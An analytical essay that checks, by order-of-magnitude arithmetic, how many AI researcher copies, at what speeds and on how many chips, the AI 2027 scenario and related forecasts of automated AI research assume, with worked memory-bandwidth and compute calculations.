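# Checking the research labour assumed in scenarios of rapid AI progress

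## What research-acceleration scenarios claim

In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, a fictional American company runs 200,000 copies of an AI coding system in March 2027. By December of that year, the company has an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a technical supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how long human researchers would need to make the same progress without AI help. Their median guesses for the three steps from the first system to the second are 4, 19 and 95 years. The scenario therefore fits many decades of human research into about nine months.

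Forecasts of this kind claim that once AI systems do the work of AI researchers, AI will improve faster, and that the improvement will supply still more research labour. AI 2027 is the natural one to check because its authors published their arithmetic. They do not present the figures as measurements, and Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that their forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgment. A note of November 2025 explains that 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for human-level AI and that their medians were somewhat later. The exact date matters little for this check, because a workforce of a given size needs a certain quantity of chips whether it appears in 2027 or in 2035.

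### The feedback loop

The loop begins when AI systems take over research tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into selecting experiments (having ideas, ranking them, interpreting results) and implementing them (writing the code, running it, watching for faults). They expect AI to learn implementation first, because training data for coding is plentiful and it is easier to tell whether a program works than whether a research idea was worth pursuing. So in their forecast, AI coders first work under human scientists, and full automation comes later.

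This workforce then improves AI software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use "software" to mean basically everything except the hardware, including the structure of the neural network, the training algorithm, the data, and the surrounding programs that let a model use tools such as a web browser.

Finally, better software yields more labour or better labour. An efficiency improvement lets an AI do the same work with less computing power. If each copy needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many copies. A capability improvement lets a copy do something its predecessors could not. Eth and Davidson point out that the distinction is not sharp, since a company can use what it saves on training to train a larger and more capable model. In either case, the new labour goes into improving the software further, which repeats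 the loop.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that, under full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The paper's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

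The loop does not guarantee acceleration, and Chan and colleagues list four frictions that work against it. Easy discoveries come first, so later ones take more labour, and extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. Experiments need chips and data, which may not grow as fast as the workforce. A few tasks that AI cannot do may hold up all the rest. Some processes also take time regardless of the number of researchers; a large training run, for example, can last three months or more. Much of the disagreement between believers and sceptics is about how strong these frictions are.

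### From Good's argument to economic models

The idea is much older than language models. Good (1966), a mathematician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In the abstract of the paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones, but declined to guess what principles they would use.

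Good's argument, which contains no quantities, gives a reason to think that such a machine could improve on its own design. It doesn't establish how quickly or how far, since even a brilliant designer may find each improvement harder than the last. It also starts from a machine that already outdoes everyone at everything, while the newer scenarios start the loop earlier, with systems that are good at one part of AI research. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* also offered a concept without a calculation. It quoted Good's definition and made superhuman intelligence the essence of a "singularity", a term that John von Neumann had used for accelerating technical progress in general.

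The calculations came in the 2020s, when forecasters borrowed equations from the economics of innovation in which the rate of progress depends on the amount of research labour and on how far the technology has already advanced. Eth and Davidson used such a model to compare the pace of past software improvement with the growth of the human research effort behind it. They found that software has probably improved faster than the effort has grown, which in their model means that fully automated research would speed itself up. Chan and colleagues ran a similar model on newer estimates and got a tenfold acceleration within about a year and a half of full automation, assuming that neither computing power nor data runs short. That assumption is large but explicit, so readers can dispute it with evidence, which they could not do with Good's "unquestionably".

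### Software progress and growth in chips

AI improves because developers use more computing power and find better ways to use it. AI 2027 credits each with about half of recent progress. The scenarios concentrate on software because its feedback is faster. Better chips take years to design, manufacture and install in new data centres, while a company can use an improved algorithm almost at once. Eth and Davidson hold the stock of hardware fixed throughout their analysis, although they expect it to keep growing.

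Speeding up software alone therefore speeds up AI as a whole by a smaller factor. Suppose algorithms improve ten times as fast as usual while chips improve at the usual rate. If each normally contributes half of AI progress, total progress runs at (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 times the usual rate. AI 2027 similarly pairs a tenfold software speed-up with an overall speed-up of about fivefold.

Sceptics reply that software research itself needs computing power, because researchers have to run experiments to learn which algorithms work. Alexander responds in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He grants that the objection is right in direction but offers two answers. First, researchers who think faster must gain something even if they get no more chips. Second, when the AI 2027 team asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI helpers and the same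 computing power, most said somewhat faster. The respondents were guessing about a situation none of them had experienced, so their answers are much better evidence that the work would speed up than of how much.

### Terms and units

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model, and experiment compute is the computing power used to test research ideas, including through trial training runs. Both come from the same stock of chips, so a company that runs more AI systems as researchers has less compute for their experiments. Since chips differ in power, forecasters often convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. A newer chip that is as powerful as three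 H100s counts as three H100-equivalents.

A parallel copy is one of many instances of a model running at the same time. Each copy may count as less than one human worker. In AI 2027, for example, 200,000 copies are equivalent to 50,000 human coders.

Serial speed is how many times faster than a human one copy of a model finishes a task. It can differ from the speed at which the copy produces text, because a model that writes thirty times faster than a person can lose that advantage by following a wrong lead or waiting for a program to finish. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify that their superhuman coder completes tasks in a thirtieth of the time a human takes, whether or not it writes or "thinks" thirty times faster. However, a footnote in AI 2027 applies the same factor of thirty to thinking speed, so the reader has to check which of the two a calculation relies on. More copies can't always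 substitute for serial speed. Ten copies at human speed supply as many human-equivalent hours of labour as one copy at ten times human speed, but if a job consists of ten steps that each depend on the one before, only the fast copy finishes it early.

The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 5, one week with AI brings as much improvement as five weeks without. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including waiting for experiments, and is relative to the pace of human research. In AI 2027's example, human research halves a training cost every year. A multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days, but only until the remaining discoveries ran out.

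### Labour, progress and capability

"A century of research in a year" can refer to labour, which is an input to research, or to progress, which is its output. If a researcher-year is what one person does in one year, any laboratory with a hundred researchers does a hundred researcher-years of labour annually. But a hundred human-only years of progress in one year would be unprecedented, where a human-only year is what a human research staff would achieve together in a year without AI.

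If a company runs 1,000 AI copies for a tenth of a year, each as skilled as a human researcher and ten times as fast, they supply 1,000 × 10 × 0.1 = 1,000 researcher-years of labour. If the progress multiplier over those five weeks is 3, the company makes 0.3 human-only years of progress. Both figures are correct, and they differ by a factor of more than three thousand. AI 2027 distinguishes labour from progress in this way. Its 50,000 coder-equivalents, each working at thirty times human speed, raise the pace of algorithmic progress only fourfold, because coding is not the only thing that limits research.

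Scenarios describe capability, meaning what the resulting system can do, by milestones, such as an AI that matches the best human coder at every coding task in AI research. Converting progress into capability requires knowing how many years of human-only research separate one milestone from the next, and nobody has measured that. Kokotajlo and Lifland give one such step a median of 19 years, with an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years. A scenario can therefore be right about its workforce and its multiplier but badly wrong about what the resulting system can do.

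### What a rough calculation can show

An order-of-magnitude check is a rough calculation meant to be right within a factor of about ten. Physicists call it a Fermi estimate, after Enrico Fermi. According to ComPADRE, a library of physics teaching material, Fermi estimated the energy of a bomb test from how far the shock wave blew scraps of paper. The official figure was about twice his, according to the broadcaster KQED.

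The standard classroom example is estimating how many piano tuners work in Chicago. AAMT's *Piano tuners*, an exercise from Australia's association of mathematics teachers, starts from 750,000 families and assumes that one in five owns a piano, which makes 150,000 pianos. A tuner who works five days a week for fifty weeks, servicing four pianos a day, services 1,000 a year. If each piano needs one tuning a year, the city has work for 150 tuners.

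Suppose someone claims that Chicago has 10,000 piano tuners. At 1,000 tunings each per year, they would perform ten million, or about 67 for every piano. No plausible correction to the inputs would make the claim credible. Ruling out claims like this is the most dependable use of the method, and the American Institute of Physics' *Physics Puzzler* lists checking whether something is even possible among the reasons physicists make such estimates.

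The method also makes it possible to identify which assumption causes two estimates to differ. Plus Magazine, a mathematics magazine, estimates about 34 tuners for the same puzzle. It also assumes that each tuner does 1,000 tunings a year, so the disagreement is entirely about demand, which is 33,750 tunings a year in Plus Magazine's estimate and 150,000 in AAMT's. A better answer would therefore come from counting pianos and finding out how often their owners have them tuned, rather than from timing tuners at work.

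The same two estimates show that a margin of error is only as reliable as the inputs, however carefully one multiplies them. Plus Magazine gives a fairly confident range of 10 to 100 for the true number, while AAMT gives an expected error of no more than a factor of 2 or 3. Each source's answer falls outside the other's range.

Checking the arithmetic also won't show whether the model is wrong. The guide *Fermi Estimates* warns against assuming that twice the input always gives twice the result. In its example, thirty motorcycles carry thirty people down a highway at 60 miles an hour, but adding enough motorcycles causes a traffic jam. Researchers who compete for the same chips may similarly slow each other down.

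A scenario that fails a check by a factor of a thousand needs different assumptions, but passing shows only that the scenario is possible. For example, there could be enough chips to run 200,000 copies of a model even if nobody ever builds one useful enough to copy.

### A sequence of checks

The following order works for any scenario that supplies numbers, and for one that does not it shows which numbers are missing.

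1. Write down the workforce: how many parallel copies, at what serial speed, with what skill and for how long. Multiply these into researcher-years.
2. Work out how many H100-equivalents it takes to run that many copies at that speed, and compare the result with the chips the company could plausibly have.
3. Convert copies or tokens into human researchers, and note how much of the answer depends on the number of tokens that a day of human work is worth.
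4. Multiply the progress multiplier by the time that passes to get human-only years, and keep them separate from the researcher-years.
5. Ask how much faster research would really go with a workforce of that size and speed.
6. Check whether enough experiment compute remains for the workforce to test its ideas.
7. See whether each round of improvement adds enough labour to make the next round quicker, or whether the acceleration dies away.
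8. Compare the assumptions with what AI companies report about their own research.
9. Where careful estimates still disagree by a factor of ten or more, trace the gap to the input that causes it before choosing between them.

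## Writing out the labour a scenario assumes

To compare the AI workforces in different scenarios, a reader needs the date and the share of the company's compute that runs the workforce, as well as the number of copies, serial speed, skill and working time that the first check covers. It also helps to record whether the author stipulated each figure as part of a definition, calculated it from other estimates, or put it into a story to make a scene concrete. Nobody can refute a definition, but a reader can ask when, if ever, a real system will meet it. A reader can recompute a calculated figure with other inputs. A figure in a story may have a careful calculation behind it or none at all.

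### The milestones in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland organise their forecast around four milestones, and their definition of the first, a superhuman coder, specifies the AI workforce. A company reaches this milestone when 5% of its compute is enough to run thirty times as many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as it has human researchers, and each agent finishes coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best coder. The agents must also match other top coders in those coders' specialities. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that means 30,000 agents doing the work of 900,000 of its best coders on 5% of its compute. The definition covers coding but not choosing which experiments to run.

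The second milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, extends both factors of thirty to every cognitive task in AI research. The superintelligent AI researcher keeps both factors and is also more skilled. If the best researcher in the company is worth three median ones, this system is worth nine of the best. The standard for artificial superintelligence is similar, but it covers every cognitive task and compares the AI with whole professions instead of one company's staff.

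Several footnotes change the meaning of the first milestone's definition. An agent may use more than one copy of the model at once, such as to make several attempts and keep the best. The number of human researchers is the number the company would have employed without research automation, so the company can't reach the milestone by dismissing people. The speed excludes time spent waiting for experiments, so an agent thirty times as fast as a human may still have to wait for a training run to finish. The 5% is about the share that the authors expected companies to devote to this purpose by then.

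Working hours are easy to overlook. Kokotajlo and Lifland remark that their agents are arguably sixty or a hundred times as fast as a top human, instead of thirty, because AI systems need no rest. Those figures correspond to a human who works about 84 or 50 hours a week, respectively. Lifland wanted to raise one of their estimates of the resulting speed-up to account for this, but Kokotajlo preferred to leave it alone, partly because longer hours are worth less than faster thinking. Anyone who converts the scenario into years of labour has to make the same choice, which can change the answer by a factor of two or three.

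### The workforce month by month

In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2 at the start of 2027. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and implementing experiments, but only as good as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist at deciding which experiments are worth running. AI 2027 puts "thousands" of these automated researchers to work, which is too imprecise a number to use in a calculation.

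In March, Agent-3 replaces it, and the figures become exact. Its 200,000 copies count as 50,000 top human coders working at thirty times human speed. Each coder therefore corresponds to four copies, which fits the footnote about agents that use several copies. The 50,000 is also about thirty times the number of researchers that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the company to employ in 2027, which implies roughly 1,700 researchers.

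So the March workforce is just large enough to meet the definition of a superhuman coder, which deserves some suspicion. The supply of chips may well determine how many copies the company can run, but the scenario gives no calculation for the factor of four that converts 200,000 copies into the 50,000 coders the definition needs. If a coder took eight copies instead, the company would have 25,000 coders, or about fifteen per researcher, and would miss its milestone with the same chips.

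By June there are 250,000 copies, running on 6% of the company's compute, while experiments take another 25%. The text gives no speed for that month. The authors borrow a phrase from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and write that OpenBrain has a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The phrase contains no number, so a reader who meets it elsewhere shouldn't assume that it means 250,000. Human researchers, whom a count of AI copies leaves out, still give high-level direction, and research would slow by 50% without them.

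In September the company runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about fifty times human thinking speed. Even at human speed, a single copy is better at AI research than any person. The scenario's statement that "a year passes every week" inside this workforce follows from the speed alone, since fifty weeks is about a year, and it would be equally true of ten copies.

Multiplying the March figures gives 50,000 × 30 = 1.5 million coders' worth of labour at any moment, or 125,000 coder-years in a month. These aren't researcher-years, because the March system matches the best humans only at coding. The September workforce is equivalent to 300,000 × 50 = 15 million people if each copy counts as one researcher, or 3.75 million if it still takes four copies to match one researcher. The September speed is how fast the copies think, whereas the March equivalence is about finished work, so even the lower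 figure assumes that faster thinking shortens every task by the same proportion.

The count should also include only the copies that do research. In March, three of OpenBrain's data centres are full of Agent-2 copies that produce training data. In *Compute Forecast*, another technical supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) expects a leading company in early 2027 to use 27% of its compute to generate such data, 20% to serve customers, 3% to monitor its models and only 6% to run automated researchers. Counting every running copy as a researcher could therefore overstate the research workforce about ninefold.

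### Checking the figures against each other

Before comparing a scenario with the outside world, one can check whether its own numbers are consistent with each other. Romeo Dean wrote the compute supplement and co-wrote AI 2027, and both documents give numbers of copies and their speeds for 2027.

They use different units, however. A chart in the scenario puts human thinking speed at 10 words a second, so the March copies, at thirty times that speed, produce 300 words a second. Kokotajlo and Lifland give about 400 tokens a second for a workforce of the same size. Together these imply three-quarters of a word per token, which makes it possible to put all the figures on one scale:

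| Period in 2027 | Source | Copies | Speed of each copy | Output of all copies, in words per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | AI 2027 | 200,000 | 300 words/s | 60 million |
| January–March | Dean, table | 300,000 | 230 tokens/s | 52 million |
| September | AI 2027 | 300,000 | 500 words/s | 150 million |
| July–September | Dean, table | 500,000 | 360 tokens/s | 135 million |
| October–December | Dean, table | 600,000 | 430 tokens/s | 194 million |
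| End of year | Dean, summary | 1 million | 500 words/s | 500 million |

The spring and autumn figures for total output differ by less than a fifth. Although the supplement has many more copies than the scenario, its copies are slower. A company can use the same computing power to run many slow copies of a model or fewer fast ones, so the two figures could reflect nearly the same computing power used in different ways.

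That explanation fails for the end of the year. In the summary of the supplement, the company runs more copies than in the table, and each copy is faster, although both passages assume that the copies use 6% of the company's compute. Total output is 2.6 times as high in the summary. Timing explains little of this difference, because output in the table grows by around half from one quarter to the next, so output on the last day of December should be perhaps a fifth above the quarter's average. In a third passage, Dean describes the average for 2027 as around 300,000 copies at twenty times human thinking speed, but the four quarters in his table average 450,000 copies at about twenty-five times.

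Most likely the summary and the table come from different drafts or versions of the calculation. A factor of 2.6 is small for a forecast of this kind and would not change the result of an order-of-magnitude check. It isn't evidence that either figure is too high or that the workforce is impossible, but it does set a minimum for the uncertainty. If one author's estimates of the same quantity differ this much, neither is precise enough to quote to two significant figures, and a difference of that size can't support an argument.

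Agreement between the documents is also weak evidence, because they share their assumptions. Dean labels his calculation of copies and speeds an informed forecast, but it starts from the 6% share of compute used to run the copies. He labels the part of the supplement that contains this share "exploratory and uncertain", a best guess, so the number of copies can't be better grounded than that.

A more consequential mismatch concerns the skill of the 200,000 copies. In AI 2027, they are superhuman coders in March. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the same figures, 200,000 copies equivalent to 50,000 workers at thirty times human speed, for the superhuman AI researcher, which arrives in August in the scenario. By September the scenario has 300,000 copies at fifty times human thinking speed. Someone who takes the March number from AI 2027 and the skill from Kokotajlo and Lifland will therefore credit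 OpenBrain with a complete staff of automated researchers five months early.

The dates also differ. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the scenario, while the median in the takeoff forecast is April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that they kept adjusting the forecast after fixing the plot. They consider the scenario's dates nearly as plausible as their medians, which is reasonable given the width of the interval.

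### Other scenarios in the same terms

Most forecasts of automated research give fewer figures. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands "within a year or two". Ball wrote this in 2026, so the larger numbers are for 2027 or 2028. He does not specify how fast the AI workers are or what share of compute they use, but he does describe their skill in some detail. He says current models write code very well, are less reliable at running experiments over several days, and often fail altogether at proposing interesting hypotheses. He imagines a brilliant human researcher with an army of automated junior researchers to test ideas.

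How Ball's forecast compares with AI 2027 depends on what he means by "effective", and his text supports two readings. If he is counting copies, hundreds of thousands is about the same as the scenario's 200,000 to 300,000. If he means the equivalent of that many human workers, his workforce is between two and fifteen times smaller than the scenario's in March 2027, which supplies 1.5 million coders' worth of labour. Without a serial speed, we cannot convert his figure into researcher-years.

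AI Futures Project, the team behind AI 2027, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040* is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), presenting a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, say the plan would pause AI in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts. By then the AI population would be doubling once or twice a year.

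In the interview, Kokotajlo mentions AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed and says "there's a billion of them". That is equivalent to 100 billion people, or nearly 70,000 times the March workforce in AI 2027. But Kokotajlo supposed a billion researchers in order to argue that a decade of purely human research would probably not be enough to make superintelligence safe, while that many human-level AI researchers might manage it in a few years. The figure is for the 2030s, after years of further chip production, and doesn't describe one company's staff.

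Rodriguez and Cox also list a proposal to reserve 80% of compute for serving customers and leave 20% for research and development. The 20% would have to cover experiments as well as running the AI researchers, so the researchers' share would be smaller than 20%. In Dean's projection, experiments use several times as much compute as the researchers by late 2027.

The table below collects the figures. "Missing" means that the passage containing the forecast has no such figure.

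| Source and date of workforce | Copies or workers | Speed relative to a human | Skill | Share of compute | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, superhuman coder, March 2027 | 30 agents per human researcher | 30, finishing tasks | Best coder | 5% | Definition |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, superhuman AI researcher, 2027 | 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 agents | 30, finishing tasks | Best researcher | 5% | Calculated |
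| AI 2027, March 2027 | 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 coders | 30 | Best coder | 6%, from Dean | Story, with a calculation behind it |
| AI 2027, June 2027 | 250,000 copies | Missing | Best coder | 6% | Story, with a calculation behind it |
| AI 2027, September 2027 | 300,000 copies | 50, thinking | Better than any human researcher | 6%, from Dean | Story, with a calculation behind it |
| Dean, late 2027 | 600,000 to 1 million copies | 32 to 50, thinking | Superintelligent | 6% | Calculated |
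| Hyperdimensional, 2027 or 2028 | Hundreds of thousands of workers | Missing | Junior researcher | Missing | Forecast without a calculation |
| Kokotajlo in Rodriguez and Cox, 2030s | 1 billion | 100, thinking | Human-level researcher | Missing | Supposition in an argument |

An author can reasonably leave an entry out. Ball's essay is about whether governments should prepare for automated research, and it would lose little if the workforce turned out three times smaller. But missing entries limit what a critic can test. A critic can work out whether a company has enough chips for the workforces in AI 2027, because AI 2027 gives a speed and a share of compute. To do the same for Ball's forecast, the critic would have to make up both numbers, and the check would then test the critic's assumptions rather than the forecast.

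Readers should also not fill a gap in one row with a figure from another. AI 2027 made thirty times human speed a familiar figure, but there it started as part of a definition. Combining it with Ball's hundreds of thousands of workers creates a new scenario that neither Ball nor the AI 2027 team has defended.

### How the authors have revised AI 2027

Revisions to AI 2027 have mostly concerned its dates. In July 2025, three months after publication, the authors reported that changes to their forecast had made the median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later, though they still regarded 2027 as a serious possibility. In December they replaced the scenario's graph of AI progress because they had generated the original curve incorrectly. In the same note, they clarified that Lifland's median for the superhuman coder at the time of publication, after allowing for factors outside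 the model, had been 2030. On 31 December they published a new model of both the timing and the speed of the transition.

The dates have since stayed later than in the original story. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox, while AI 2027 has it in August 2027. In the second scenario, according to the AI Futures Project, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not intervened. That is more than two years later than in the first scenario.

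These figures may also point to a slower transition. In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives four months after full automation. The newer dates, the end of 2028 for full automation and 2030 for superintelligence, are at least a year apart. But the 2028 date is one author's median, while the 2030 date is an event in a scenario written by a team, so the difference is only weak evidence that the authors now expect a longer interval.

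The notes on the scenario's page do not change the 200,000 copies or the factor of thirty. But a later date for the superhuman coder affects the workforce, because the company will own more chips by then. Dean projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year through 2027. At that rate, a delay of a year and a half would give it about six times as much, although he expects growth in chip production to slow after 2027. The same 5% of compute would then run considerably more copies of a model of the same size. Anyone who moves the superhuman coder to late 2028 and keeps the 200,000 copies is therefore assuming a smaller share of compute, a model that needs more compute per copy, or slower growth in chips, and should say which.

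## Checking the number of copies against the available chips

Dividing the compute a company sets aside for AI researchers by the compute each one uses shows whether it could run a given workforce. If a copy working at the required speed takes two H100-equivalents, a company that sets aside 400,000 can run 200,000 copies. Both numbers are hard to find, because companies rarely disclose how many chips they use and almost never disclose how much compute their best models need to run.

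### Estimating copies from training compute

An older version of the division replaces the chip count with the computing speed used in training, since a company can run a model on the same chips that trained it. Tom Davidson, Eth's co-author, applied this to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. He assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations (additions and multiplications) over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A model performs about two operations per parameter (a number learned in training) for each token it generates. Davidson assumed 500 billion parameters, so each token would take 10¹² operations and the training chips could generate 3 million tokens a second. He counted 10 tokens a second as one copy at human speed, which makes 300,000 copies.

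He expected ten times as many copies with each generation. If a new model has ten times the parameters and learns from ten times the data, training it takes a hundred times the compute, but generating each token takes only ten times as much. Amodei reasoned similarly in *Machines of Loving Grace*, the 2024 essay that contains his "country of geniuses" phrase. He wrote that the resources used to train such a model could run millions of instances of it, at ten to a hundred times human speed.

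The same method gives estimates of the "AGI population", the number of human-level AI systems that could run at once when such systems first exist. Suppose that a company trains one in 2030 with 2 × 10²⁹ operations over 100 days. Its chips can then perform 2.3 × 10²² operations a second. If each token still takes as many operations as Davidson assumed for GPT-4, the company can run 2.3 billion copies at human speed. If the number of operations per token rises tenfold for each hundredfold increase in training compute, as he expected, the company can run about 28 million. If it rises in proportion to training compute, the company can run only about 350,000. The chips are the same in all three cases, so the spread, a factor of about 6,700, comes entirely from the number of operations per token. Estimates of this kind mostly fall between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of human equivalents.

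### Batch size and working memory

Training compute measures arithmetic, but when a model writes text, its chips usually spend longer fetching numbers from memory than calculating with them, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processors must load the model's weights (its parameters) and the copy's working memory. This working memory, called the KV cache, holds intermediate results for each token the copy has read or written. Without it, the model would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token.

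Many copies can share one set of weights. The processors load the weights once and produce the next token for every copy in the group, and the number of copies in the group is the batch size. Copies can't share working memory in the same way, since each is working on a different text. The speed is therefore roughly:

tokens per second for each copy = memory bandwidth / (weights + batch size × working memory per copy)

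Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chips can load per second. With a bigger batch, each load of the weights serves more copies, so total output rises, but every copy slows down because the chips have more working memory to load at each step. A company that wants faster copies can shrink the batch or spread one set of weights over more chips. Spreading the weights adds bandwidth, but the chips then have to exchange data with each other, and at some point the exchange takes longer than the loading.

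### Reproducing the figure for early 2027

Dean projects that the leading company will use 7 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027. He gives the AI researchers 6% of that, about 400,000 H100-equivalents, as 4,000 specialised chips that he expects the company to design for running models. Each chip has sixty times the silicon area of an H100 and can calculate as fast as 100 H100s, load 720 terabytes (TB) a second and hold 17.8 TB in memory.

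The model has 10 trillion parameters. Its weights take up 5 TB at four bits (half a byte) per parameter. That leaves 12.8 TB on a chip, of which Dean reserves 1.8 TB for other purposes. He fits 440 copies into the remaining 11 TB, so each copy has 0.025 TB of working memory.

Dean's published result is 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second. He does not explain how many chips share one set of weights, but groups of four chips running 300 copies reproduce his result. Four chips load 4 × 720 = 2,880 TB a second. At each step they have to load 5 TB of weights and 300 × 0.025 = 7.5 TB of working memory, so each copy produces 2,880 / 12.5, or about 230, tokens a second. The company has enough chips for 1,000 such groups, which makes 300,000 copies. With six chips per group, the formula comes within about 1% of Dean's speeds for the other three quarters of 2027.

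The March workforce in the scenario, 200,000 copies each running at about 400 tokens a second, fits on the same 4,000 chips. This requires groups of ten chips, with 500 copies per group, for which the formula gives 7,200 / 17.5, or 411 tokens a second. So in terms of memory, AI 2027's workforce is consistent with its chip forecast.

Dean also works out two extremes for 1,000 chips. The table adds the four-chip arrangement for comparison.

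| Arrangement of 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip per set of weights, 440 copies on each | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Four chips per set of weights, 300 copies on each group | 75,000 | 230 | 17.3 million |
| Ten chips per set of weights, 10 copies on each group | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

Going from 45 to 230 tokens a second makes each copy five times as fast and reduces total output by only 13%. Going on to 1,350 makes each copy another six times as fast but cuts the remaining output by more than 90%. A critic therefore can't divide the scenario's total output by just any speed to get a number of copies. As speed rises, the number of copies falls roughly in proportion up to a few hundred tokens a second, and more than proportionally beyond that.

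### Changing the context length and the model

Dean's inputs imply 250 gigabytes of working memory per copy, ten times the 25 gigabytes he gives. He assumes an average context (the text a copy has in view) of 20,000 tokens, with 50,000 values per token in each of the model's 250 layers. That makes 250 billion values, or 250 gigabytes at one byte per value. At that size, 300,000 copies would not fit on his 4,000 chips, because they would need 75,000 TB and the chips hold 71,200 TB in total.

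His smaller figure nonetheless seems reasonable, judging by later models. Designers have learned to compress working memory. Epoch AI calculates that Kimi K2.6, an openly available model from the company Moonshot, needs about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, which implies 0.7 gigabytes for 20,000. Kimi has a tenth as many parameters as Dean's model, but even allowing for that, 25 gigabytes looks like more than enough.

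The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the number of copies at 300,000. It lists the speeds the formula allows, which take only memory into account.

| Change | Tokens per second, each copy |
|---|---|
| None | 230 |
| Context of 5,000 tokens | 419 |
| Context of 128,000 tokens | 54 |
| Model with 2 trillion parameters | 339 |
| Model with 20 trillion parameters | 165 |
| 3% of compute instead of 6% | 144 |
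| 12% of compute instead of 6% | 329 |

Context length matters more here than the size of the weights, because the working memory of 300 copies already takes up more space than the weights they share. Dean's figure of 20,000 tokens is close to Epoch AI's average of about 25,000 for a coding agent's requests. But a long coding session can reach several hundred thousand tokens, and research projects are long. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reports that long conversations strain the chips' fast memory, so operators have to move part of the working memory to slower storage.

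### Measured efficiency and the limits of arithmetic

Dean assumes that chips load data at their rated speed. Epoch AI fitted a model to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5 and found that the chips achieved about 30% of that speed, with a further delay of about 5 milliseconds at every step. The lower loading speed alone would cut the output of Dean's copies from 230 tokens a second to 69. However, most providers probably use speculative decoding, which Dean leaves out. A small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them in one step. Where memory is the limit, this roughly triples the speed. Combining the 30%, the tripling and the delay gives about 150 tokens a second, two-thirds of Dean's figure.

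The delay matters most for very fast copies. At 5 milliseconds a step, a model can take at most 200 steps a second, or 600 tokens with speculative decoding, however much bandwidth it has. In September 2027 of the scenario, each copy runs at 500 words a second, or about 670 tokens. Reaching that speed would require shorter delays than those of the systems Epoch AI examined, which is quite possible on chips designed for the purpose.

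Arithmetic is a tighter limit than memory if Dean's model uses all of its 10 trillion parameters for every token. The 300,000 copies produce 69 million tokens a second. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 2 × 10¹³ operations, so the copies need 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second. If the company's chips, like Nvidia's current ones, do four-bit arithmetic four times as fast as sixteen-bit arithmetic, 400,000 H100-equivalents can perform at most 1.6 × 10²¹ operations a second. Epoch AI's fit suggests that chips reach about 65% of their maximum, which would allow only 52 million tokens a second, or 173 per copy.

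That is still close to the published figure, but it leaves no capacity for reading. An agent has to read files, error messages and experimental results, so it reads far more than it writes, and each new token it reads takes about as much arithmetic as one it writes. For coding agents, Epoch AI assumes 25,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. If all of that input were new, the chips could produce only 2 million tokens of output a second. If nine-tenths of it were already in working memory from earlier steps, they could produce 15 million, or about 50 tokens a second per copy.

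A sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, would avoid the problem. Kimi K2.6, for example, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token. If Dean's model had 10 trillion parameters and used 1 trillion per token, it would need about the same memory but only a tenth of the arithmetic. With nine-tenths of the input already in working memory, the chips would then have more than enough computing capacity. His workforce is therefore much more plausible with a sparse model than with the "dense-equivalent" one he describes.

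A direct measurement would be better than any of these calculations. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware, has a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can run per megawatt at a set speed.

### The chips companies have

The early years of Dean's April 2025 forecast can now be checked. He expected the leading company to average 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI went from 386,000 at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025, which averages about 0.9 million if growth was at a constant percentage rate.

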